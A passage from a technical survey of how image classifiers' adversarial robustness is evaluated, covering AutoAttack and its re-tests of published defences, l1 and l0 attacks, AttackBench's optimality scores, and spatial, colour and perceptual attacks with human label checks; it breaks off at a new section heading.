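*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a wrong class as flat near the current image. It estimates the distance to that boundary by dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the size of that difference's gradient. Then it moves to the estimated boundary, pulls the result back towards the original image, and repeats, keeping the closest misclassified image it has found. AutoAttack runs FAB against one target class at a time, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's thousand classes.

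*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the network's scores, not its gradients, so misleading gradients have no effect on its search. At each step it changes a square patch at a random position, keeping the perturbation near the limit of the budget, and retains the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the run goes on.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in a fixed order:

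1. APGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, also for nine runs of 100 iterations.
4. Square, for up to 5,000 queries.

Only images that survive one attack go on to the next. One successful attack is enough to count an image as a failure, so the order of the attacks affects the amount of computation much more than the final score. The first attack removes the easy images with little computation, and only the most resistant images go through all four.

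### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 networks that behave the same way on every run, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9 to 26.93 percent, and one MNIST defence from 64.25 percent to zero. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation.

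The re-test also changed the networks' ranking. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, 16 networks had higher reported robust accuracy than the 47.04 percent reported for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, seven of those 16 scored lower than that network, whose own accuracy fell to 44.04 percent.

Another nine tests covered defences that add randomness to the classifier. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB, whose solutions lie so close to the boundary that a small random change can make them fail. In all nine tests, robust accuracy was again lower than reported, and in seven the gap was more than 10 points.

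Targeted APGD was always less than 12 points behind the strongest of the four attacks. The other three each did far worse than the strongest in at least one case, with largest shortfalls of 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. On MNIST, Square was the strongest attack on most networks.

AutoAttack's score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 network with a discontinuous output, the four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.50 percent, but Square alone, with twice the queries and ten restarts, reduced it to 8.0 percent on a sample of 500 images. The bound was much tighter for an MNIST network trained for certification. Its AutoAttack score was 93.96 percent and its proven lower bound was 93.32 percent, so the attacks missed at most 64 vulnerable images in 10,000.

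### Redundant parts and cheaper losses

Each image that resists all four attacks requires thousands of passes through the network, where a pass is one forward or one backward computation. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack contributes by running AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and adding its attacks one at a time. They tested three adversarially trained networks and one whose defence relies on gradient masking. The table gives the l-infinity results, without random starting points, for one of the adversarially trained networks and for the network that uses gradient masking.

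| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 | Passes per image | ResNet-18 with masked gradients | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 | 35.7% | 142 |
| Targeted APGD added | 67.8% | 1,440 | 24.4% | 629 |
| FAB added | 67.8% | 3,290 | 24.4% | 1,267 |
| Square added | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.5% | 1,818 |

For the WideResNet, FAB and Square used 77 percent of the running time and found no adversarial examples that the other attacks had missed. The other two adversarially trained networks gave almost the same result, under both l-infinity and l2. Random starting points usually changed the score by 0.1 points or less. On the masked network, however, Square lowered robust accuracy by nearly 11 points.

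Two of the four attacks are therefore enough for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but an evaluator can't tell whether an unfamiliar defence is ordinary. FAB has also performed better than this study suggests. In the 2020 re-test, it beat targeted APGD on several CIFAR-10 defences, including one whose accuracy fell to 33.61 percent under APGD and 31.19 percent under FAB. All four attacks together reduced that defence's accuracy to 29.35 percent, so they succeeded on partly different images.

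A better loss can also save computation. The MIFPE loss divides all scores by the gap between the two highest before computing cross-entropy, and treats that gap as a constant when taking the gradient. After this scaling, the gap is always 1, so the probabilities never become extreme enough for rounding to erase the gradient. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that 100 iterations with this loss give results comparable to AutoAttack's 4,900.

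In one of the MIFPE paper's own tests, MIFPE does worse than AutoAttack. The defence tested adds a dummy class for each real one and counts a prediction of the dummy as correct. On one such network, the general-purpose attacks MIFPE and AutoAttack left 63.10 and 56.80 percent robust accuracy respectively, while an attack redesigned for the defence left 26.42 percent.

### Why l1 needs its own projection

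After each PGD step, the attacker must bring the image back within both the norm budget and the range from 0 to 1 for each value. Under l-infinity, both limits apply to each value separately, so the attacker can enforce them one after the other, in either order. Under l1, all values share one budget, so the order affects the result.

Suppose two colour values are 0.9 and 0.5, the l1 budget is 0.5, and a gradient step raises them by 0.6 and 0.5. Projecting onto the l1 budget alone reduces each increase by 0.3, to 0.3 and 0.2. But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping it reduces the total change to 0.3 and leaves 0.2 of the budget unused. The exact projection enforces both limits together and gives increases of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole budget.

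*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that the l1 attacks of Tramèr and Boneh and of Maini and colleagues both project onto the l1 ball and then clip to the valid pixel range, so they cannot reach part of the allowed set. Projecting exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range takes essentially the same time, and it made nearly all the attacks compared in the paper stronger.

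The range limit also changes the best direction for a step. With an l1 budget of 12 and no range limit, the steepest step puts the whole budget into the one value with the largest gradient. But the range limit prevents any value from moving by more than 1, so the steepest step under both limits moves the values with the largest gradients as far as the range allows, one after another, until the budget runs out. For a random image, this changes more than 24 values on average.

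The resulting attack, l1-APGD, initially changes a fifth of all values at each step, about 614 in a CIFAR-10 image. It then changes fewer values per step, based on how many its best perturbation has altered. A stronger version spends the first 30 percent of its iterations at three times the budget, the next 30 percent at twice the budget, and the rest within the actual budget. Croce and Hein combined l1-APGD under both losses with l1 versions of FAB and Square to make an AutoAttack for l1.

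### Sigma-zero and the l0 norm

Gradient methods cannot minimize the l0 norm directly because it counts how many values changed, not by how much. Reducing a change from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count the same, and the count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, so gradient methods have no slope to follow. Finding the solution with the fewest changed values is also NP-hard.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation,

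l0(δ) ≈ Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the gradient can push small changes towards zero. The attack minimises the sum of these counts, divided by the number of values, plus a misclassification loss. That loss is at least 1 while the prediction is correct and 0 once it is wrong. The attack therefore works mainly on causing an error until it finds one, and then on altering fewer values.

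The approximation tends to leave many tiny changes that still count under the true l0 norm. After every step, sigma-zero sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is misclassified and falls while it is not. The search therefore alternates between removing changes and restoring the misclassification, and the attack returns the misclassified image with the fewest altered values. The tests used the same settings for all 18 networks, across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

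### Robustness curves and AttackBench

Sigma-zero is a minimum-norm attack, so it returns a distance d(x) for each image. The robustness curve follows directly from these distances:

ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε,

where images misclassified from the start have distance 0. Since an attack may miss the smallest alteration, d(x) is at least as large as the true distance, and the whole curve is an upper bound.

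Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt, in *ROBIC*, to summarise the curve of accuracy against perturbation size in one number. They found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the perturbation grows, so they reported the half-distortion, the size at which accuracy drops to half its original level. They measured size as the root-mean-square change per colour value, on the 256-level scale. Under white-box attack, a standard ResNet-50 had a half-distortion of 0.10 and an accuracy of 77.9 percent on unperturbed images. An adversarially trained version had a half-distortion of 2.56, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 60.8 percent.

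*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used curves to evaluate the attacks themselves, comparing 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. Each attack was allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The study turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching for the smallest ε at which each attack succeeds.

For each image, they took the smallest distance that any attack had found. The curve built from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robustness that the whole pool supports. If A(a) is the area under the curve of attack a, A* is the area under the frontier, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, the attack's score is

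(ρ(0) · ε₀ − A(a)) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*).

AttackBench calls this score local optimality and its average over several networks global optimality. Scionis and colleagues later renamed it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI).

For example, suppose four correctly classified images have frontier distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4, and the area under the frontier is the average distance, 2.5. An attack that finds distances of 1, 3, 3 and 5 has an area of 2.75, because the curve stops at 4 and the distance of 5 counts as 4. Its score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83 percent. The most resistant image determines ε₀, and a large ε₀ pushes all scores towards 100 percent, so small differences between high scores can matter.

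On CIFAR-10, the highest global scores were 98.4 percent for sigma-zero under l0, 93.2 percent for PDPGD under l1, 92.9 percent for DDN and APGD under l2, and 97.6 percent for targeted APGD under l-infinity. The second-best attack under l0 scored 85.3 percent. PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. No attack reached 100 percent under any norm, which supports combining several attacks.

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 percent with its original code and about 26 percent with the version in ART, a widely used library. ART's version restarts five times instead of once, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. Under l2 on ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2 percent, while a version in another library, which used the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy, scored 95.9 percent.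 *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises practitioners to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

### Building an ensemble under a query budget

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but the attacks that score best alone don't necessarily form the best combination. Scionis and colleagues looked for the combination that comes closest to the frontier for a given amount of compute. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including sigma-zero and a new version of APGD that lowers its norm limit after each success and raises it after each failure. Most can also run from five random starting points, and all can target any of nine wrong classes. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries, each a forward or backward pass.

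They divided 30 published defences into 17 for building the ensembles and 13 held out for testing. After running the whole pool on the 17 and saving each attack's progress, they allocated queries greedily:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every way of raising one attack's allocation to a higher multiple of 100.
3. Divide the resulting gain in average AOI by the number of queries added, and make the change with the highest ratio.
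4. Repeat until the total budget is used up or no change helps.

A gain of 0.6 points for 200 queries thus ranks above a gain of 0.8 points for 400. Stopping at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries gives three nested ensembles, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later. None of the l2 ensembles includes DDN, a joint leader under l2 in AttackBench, presumably because other attacks find most of the adversarial examples it finds.

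The table shows the number of held-out defences, out of 13, on which the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack, first by AOI over the whole curve and then by robust accuracy at the usual budget.

| Norm | AOI | Robust accuracy at one budget | Average advantage at that budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 at 4,000 queries, 13 at 12,000 | 7 at 8,000 queries, 10 at 12,000 | 0.6 points |
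| l2 | 12 at 4,000 queries, 12 at 12,000 | 13 at every level | 1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 10 at 12,000 queries | 5 at 8,000 queries, 5 at 12,000 | −0.2 points |

The l2 result is the most convincing because it holds on both measures. Most of the advantage comes from ImageNet, where one defence fell from 20.3 percent under AutoAttack to 15.5 percent under the ensembles. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the ensembles gained at most 1.5 points. Under l-infinity, AutoAttack keeps a slight lead at the budget for which most defences are built and tested.

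The AOI comparison may slightly understate AutoAttack. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. If the true curve is convex between those points, as an exponential curve is, the lines lie above it and make the attack look weaker than it is.

The query counts are also hard to compare. AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, so it used between 219 and 3,682 queries per image at the usual l1 budget. The ensembles needed 12,000 to beat it consistently under l1. Under l2, AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per image, and the ensembles did better than AutoAttack with 4,000 on the most robust networks. The ensembles produce the whole curve with a fixed number of queries, while AutoAttack needs a separate run for each point.

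### Ranking defences over the whole curve

The crossing curves mentioned earlier, in which 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places under l2, came from AutoAttack's scores at these ten budgets. On ImageNet, all ten networks changed rank by at least two places under l-infinity. These changes are partly due to how close the networks' scores are. At the customary l2 budget, five of the CIFAR-10 defences had AutoAttack scores between 64.2 and 65.8 percent, a range of 16 images in the sample of 1,000, so a small change in ε or a different sample could reorder them.

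To rank defences without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier, the reverse of the attack frontier, using the largest distance that any defence achieves for each image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under this frontier. This equals the network's average distance to an error divided by the average for a hypothetical network that matches the best defence on every image.

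The table gives the DOI, in percent, for five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with each network's rank in brackets.

| Trained against | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 36.0 (13th) | 25.5 (14th) | 54.2 (16th) | 87.7 (1st) |
| l2 | 50.1 (5th) | 64.1 (2nd) | 82.0 (1st) | 54.5 (12th) |
| l1 | 63.4 (3rd) | 81.9 (1st) | 73.9 (3rd) | 43.3 (16th) |
| l0 | 72.2 (1st) | 17.3 (18th) | 19.9 (18th) | 13.5 (18th) |
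| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 64.6 (2nd) | 60.0 (3rd) | 60.4 (7th) | 45.6 (15th) |

The conflict between l1 and l-infinity therefore holds across whole curves, not just at the usual budgets. The last network, from Maini and colleagues, is not very weak under any norm, although it is older than several of its competitors. Training against l0 gives the narrowest protection, leaving the network near the bottom even under l1, the other sparse norm.

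The DOI removes the need to choose ε but introduces another weighting. An average distance depends heavily on the images that are hardest to attack, so a network can raise its score by resisting large perturbations that its users may never face. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the curve itself when small or large perturbations matter more. The index also depends on the other defences in the pool, so a new network that raises the frontier lowers the scores of all the others.

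### What a frontier of known attacks cannot show

An AOI of 100 percent means that an attack does at least as well as every other attack in the pool. It does not measure how far the frontier is from the true curve, because nobody knows the true curve. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, they will all be on the frontier and have excellent scores even though the network is still vulnerable.

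Scionis and colleagues face this risk because their ensembles contain only white-box attacks that follow gradients. They acknowledge that such a pool does not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. On the masked ResNet-18 that Melis and colleagues tested, a frontier built from AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks would have shown 24.4 percent robust accuracy, whereas Square reduced it to 13.5 percent. Adding black-box attacks to the pool would close this gap, and the method allows it because it needs only a distance for each image. The dummy-class defence is harder to cover, because AutoAttack already includes a black-box attack and still left more than twice as much robust accuracy as the redesigned attack.

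## Spatial, colour and other semantic attacks

Norm limits are a stand-in for unchanged meaning. If no colour value moves by more than 8/255, the picture still shows the same thing, but a picture can also keep its meaning when the change exceeds a norm limit. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large l2 distance although people see the same picture.

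The other norms have the same problem. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 image has the value 0.2 and the right half has the value 0.8, moving the edge between them by one pixel changes 32 pixels, or 96 values, by 0.6 each. This change has an l-infinity size of 0.6, an l2 size of 5.9 and an l1 size of 57.6, while the usual limits are 0.031, 0.5 and 12. Raising the limits would not solve this, because an l-infinity limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any image plain grey.

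Semantic attacks therefore limit quantities such as an angle or a displacement, rather than the change in pixel values. In most of them, these quantities are the parameters δ of a transformation A(x, δ) applied to the image.

### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the image by θ degrees around its centre and then shift it. A pixel at position (u, v) moves to

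u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The attack rotates an image by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts it by up to about a tenth of its size, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. Black pixels fill the empty corners. Because the attack has only three parameters, the angle and the two shifts, an evaluator can search nearly the whole range with a grid. The grid has five values for each shift direction and 31 angles, or 775 combinations, and each combination takes one forward pass and no gradients.

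The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under different searches of the same range.

| Search | Ordinary network | Trained against l-infinity noise | Trained on random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.62% | 80.21% | 90.02% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.69% | 33.24% | 85.92% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 20.13% | 19.38% | 79.92% |
| Full grid | 2.80% | 6.02% | 58.92% |

Trying ten random rotations and shifts lowers accuracy more than taking 200 gradient steps. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that grid search finds the most adversarial examples. In that paper, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly, so a coarse grid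 probably comes close to the true worst-case accuracy.

Training against l-infinity noise gives almost no protection against rotations and translations. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under a grid search of these transformations to 1.20 percent, compared with 26.02 percent for an ordinary network. Lost image content does not explain the failures. When Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around the CIFAR-10 images so that nothing left the frame, the grid search still reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.55 percent.

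Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid to about 70 percent. Adding a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of the input raised it to 82 percent. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had 31 percent accuracy under the grid, and the best defended network had 56 percent. Combining the transformations with l-infinity noise lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate drops, which is consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's result for mixtures of noise and rotation.

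### Warping

The stAdv attack of Xiao and colleagues moves every pixel separately. Pixel i of the new image takes its colour from the position (uᵢ + Δuᵢ, vᵢ + Δvᵢ) in the original, with interpolation between neighbouring pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and so 2,048 displacements, far too many for a grid. The attack uses gradients to minimise a misclassification loss plus τ = 0.05 times

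L_flow = Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²),

where the sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q. The penalty makes neighbours move together, so the picture bends smoothly.

L_flow is a poor budget, however, because it measures how unevenly the pixels move. Shifting the entire image by ten pixels would add nothing to it. The attack may also return a misclassified image however large its L_flow is. Against a ResNet-32 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, stAdv succeeded on 49.19 percent of attempts, while a norm-limited optimisation attack at 8/255 succeeded on 21.4 percent. These figures show that training against norm-limited attacks protects less well against stAdv, but they don't give robust accuracy at a stated limit on spatial distortion.

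The elastic attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) moves each pixel by at most ε in either direction. PGD adjusts a field of displacements within this limit, and a Gaussian blur smooths the field before the attack applies it. The blur takes weighted averages of the displacements, so the smoothed field also stays within the limit.

### Recolouring and changes to JPEG coefficients

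*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) applies a single function f to every pixel's colour, turning pixels x₁, …, xₙ into f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Pixels that had the same colour before still match afterwards. This preserves outlines and shading, so people tolerate larger changes than they would with noise.

Their attack, ReColorAdv, stores f as a lattice of 16 × 32 × 32 colours, each with its own replacement, and interpolates between them. The lattice lies in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. No coordinate may move by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that uses RGB values has a limit of 0.1, about three times the usual l-infinity budget. PGD adjusts the replacements, with a penalty when neighbouring colours move in different directions. The penalty probably matters a good deal on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 1,024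 pixels and the lattice has 16,384 points. Without it, the attack could recolour many pixels almost independently.

ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-32 from 92.2 to 3.0 percent. Converting images to greyscale before classification raised accuracy under attack to only 4.1 percent, because the attack can still change brightness, and lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 88.3 percent.

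Kang and colleagues also attack images in their JPEG-encoded form. JPEG describes each small patch as a sum of wave patterns and stores the strength of each wave. The attack uses PGD to change these strengths within an l-infinity limit, then rounds them as JPEG does and converts the result back into pixels. Changing one strength adds a faint ripple across the patch.

### Attacks limited by a learned perceptual distance

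Instead of choosing one kind of transformation, an evaluator can allow any change that people would hardly notice. That requires a computable estimate of how different two images look. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, passes both images through a neural network and compares the activations inside it:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Here φ(x) is the list of activations from all layers, after scaling the activations at each position to length 1 and dividing each layer by the square root of its number of positions.

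Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, developed two attacks for the budget d(x, x′) ≤ ε. One is a version of PGD whose steps and projections follow LPIPS. The stronger one, the Lagrangian perceptual attack or LPA, maximises

max over i ≠ y of (zᵢ(x′) − z_y(x′)) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The first term is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The second term is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess over it. The attack varies λ to find a misclassified image within the budget.

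The evaluator also has to choose the network that computes φ. Using the classifier under test would mean measuring distance differently for each model, which would make scores hard to compare. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same older network, AlexNet, for all testing. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, its distances had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the changes.

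### Composite attacks

A real photograph may be tilted, dim and noisy at once. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining a brightness change with noise can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose two pixels have the value 0.8, and an attacker may darken the image by up to 10 percent and then use noise to change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening can lower both pixels to 0.72, and noise can then raise the first to 0.75. Noise alone could not produce this image because it cannot lower a pixel from 0.8 to 0.72, and neither could darkening alone, because it keeps equal pixels equal.

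They trained ResNet-32 networks against colour changes, l-infinity noise of 8/255, stAdv warping, or all of them together, and then attacked each network in each of these ways.

| Trained against | No attack | Colour | Noise | Warping | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Colour | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
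| Warping | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three combined | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Training against noise also protects against recolouring, but training against warping helps little with other attacks. The training seems to have been weak, since the noise-trained network is only 30.6 percent accurate under noise. The combined search is also imperfect, because in the last row warping alone lowers accuracy slightly more than the combined attack, which could have matched it by warping without recolouring or adding noise.

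The order of the changes matters because many of them do not commute. For example, if two pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.9, adding 0.2 to the brightness pushes both to the maximum of 1, and multiplying by 0.8 to reduce contrast then makes both 0.8, which erases the difference between them. In the opposite order, they become 0.84 and 0.92. With five changes, there are 120 possible orders.

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) introduces a composite adversarial attack that searches over the order as well as the settings:

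1. Choose an initial order and initial settings for every change.
2. Apply the changes in that order. Each one starts from the image that the previous one produced and uses PGD steps to adjust its own setting within its own limit.
3. Choose a new order. The simple way is to shuffle. The scheduled way builds a substitute image in which every position in the sequence is a weighted blend of all the changes, optimises the weights, and then gives each position the change with the largest weight.
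4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

*CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for these attacks, includes a demonstration in which users can reorder them and see how the prediction changes. Its leaderboard has separate columns for AutoAttack, semantic changes, and "full attacks", which combine semantic changes with l-infinity noise.

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Semantic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
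| WideResNet-34-10, trained on composite attacks | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

The larger network scores 24 points higher than the smaller one under AutoAttack but 53 points lower under semantic changes. The smaller network was trained on composite semantic changes, though, so its 70.33 percent is weak evidence of how it would perform against attacks not used in its training.

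### Tests on attacks unseen in training

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, which trains a network against a faster version of LPA. If the LPIPS budget covers most changes people would not notice, the network should also resist attacks it was not trained on. They tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 1, twice the usual size.

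| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, with AlexNet distances | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

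PAT has the highest union accuracy without training on any of the four attacks, but its accuracy on unaltered images falls by at least 12 points. On ImageNet-100, with a JPEG attack added, its best version had a union accuracy of 32.5 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for l2 training and 0.5 percent for l-infinity training. The full LPA still reduced that version's accuracy to 2.4 percent.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), a much expanded version of the paper by Kang and colleagues, introduces a broader benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It has eight core attacks that defenders may not train on. Two are the elastic and JPEG attacks. Four others overlay wood-grain rings, striped noise, coloured polygons or snowflakes. Another blurs blocks of the image into large pixels, and the last imitates a corrupted file by greying the image and shifting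 the colour channels within horizontal bands. PGD adjusts the settings of each attack within a limit. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength.

| Network | No attack | l-infinity PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against l-infinity | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
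| ResNet-50, trained against l2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, trained against l-infinity | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are large networks with extensive pre-training and no adversarial training. They do well on UA2 even though norm attacks defeat them, so a network can score well without resisting norm attacks. But UA2 is an average, and union accuracy cannot exceed the value in the last column. ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, classifies 39.1 percent of images correctly under the elastic attack and none under the JPEG attack.

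DINOv2's first place also needs checking with stronger attacks. Its l-infinity accuracy was 15.3 percent under plain PGD but fell to zero under two versions of APGD together. UA2 relies on plain PGD, so it may overstate DINOv2's resistance to the semantic attacks as well.

Searching well matters as much for these attacks as for norm-bounded ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2 percent accuracy against the eight attacks when their settings were not optimised. In a separate comparison, a random search with 1,000 forward passes per image left 74.1 percent accuracy, while a gradient search left 7.2 percent. Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for rotation, probably because a grid can cover the three settings in their attack but not the thousands that describe a snowfall or a warp.

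Training against larger l-infinity perturbations can reduce robustness to other attacks. Kang and colleagues tested ImageNet-100 networks on six unseen attacks and scored accuracy under each attack relative to the best accuracy achieved by training against it. As the l-infinity training budget rose from 4/255 to 32/255, the score under l-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The best l2-trained network averaged 50.7 on those unseen attacks.

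PAT's advantage shrinks on attacks that its designers did not choose. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues on ImageNet-100, PAT averaged 15 points higher than l2 training on unseen attacks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, PAT's UA2 was 26.2 percent. This is 3.6 or 1.2 points above the best norm-trained network, for which Kaufmann and colleagues give both 22.6 and 25.0 percent. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised PAT's UA2 to 29.5 percent.

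Two other methods produced larger gains on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Combining l-infinity training at 4/255 with PixMix, a method that blends other pictures into the training images, raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 percent. A network trained with learned noise for several norms reached 51.1 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for l-infinity training.

### Whether the label survives

The main objection to all these scores is that a strong semantic attack may change what the image shows. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, and heavy snow can hide a dog. The test may then count correct answers as errors. Norm attacks with large budgets have the same problem, but it is more likely with semantic attacks because they are designed to make large changes.

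Researchers have asked people different questions about altered images. Xiao and colleagues showed an original image next to its stAdv version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered image in 47 percent of 2,740 answers, close to the 50 percent expected if they could not tell the two apart. Laidlaw and colleagues showed two images in turn, for one second each, and asked whether they were the same.

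Whether an image looks realistic and whether the change goes unnoticed are both imperfect tests of whether the label still holds. A realistic image can belong to another class, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A change that nobody notices should preserve the label, but requiring this would exclude visible snow or a visible tilt that leaves no doubt about the object.

Kaufmann and colleagues asked four raters to label each image by choosing from a list of classes or marking it as too corrupted, and they used the majority answer.

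| Images | Correct label | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Average over the eight attacks | 91.2% | 4.5% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch (the imitation of a corrupted file) | 80.2% | 16.0% |

At medium strength, the objection explains little of the networks' failures. People lose about four points on average, while the best network falls from 86.1 to 27.7 percent. Glitch is a partial exception, since people fail on a fifth of its images, but DINOv2 fails on more than four fifths. The study may somewhat overstate how recognisable the attacked images are, because raters were told that one of the listed labels was correct and asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary, so they could sometimes guess from very little. The results also do not show that images stay recognisable at the benchmark's high-strength setting.

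An evaluator can limit the problem by stating each bound in the attack's own units, such as degrees, pixels of displacement or steps in a colour space, and then checking it with people. Kang and colleagues stopped increasing an attack's strength once it confused people or lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy below 25 percent. An evaluator can check more directly by collecting people's labels at several strengths, with unaltered images mixed in, and keeping the largest strength at which people label the altered images about as accurately as the unaltered ones. The images should come from attacks on the network under test or one of similar robustness, because fooling a robust network may require changes that also mislead people. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, generated each attack's images against a network trained to resist that attack.

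Some attacks, such as those that use a generative model to produce the altered image, have no such units. Kaufmann and colleagues left generative attacks out of ImageNet-UA partly because they are often hard to bound. For these attacks, the evaluator would need people to label the successful adversarial examples and should count only those that still show the original class.

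## Combining results from many attacks into one score

An evaluation with several attacks produces a table with a row for each test image and a column for each attack. There are three common ways to reduce it to one number:

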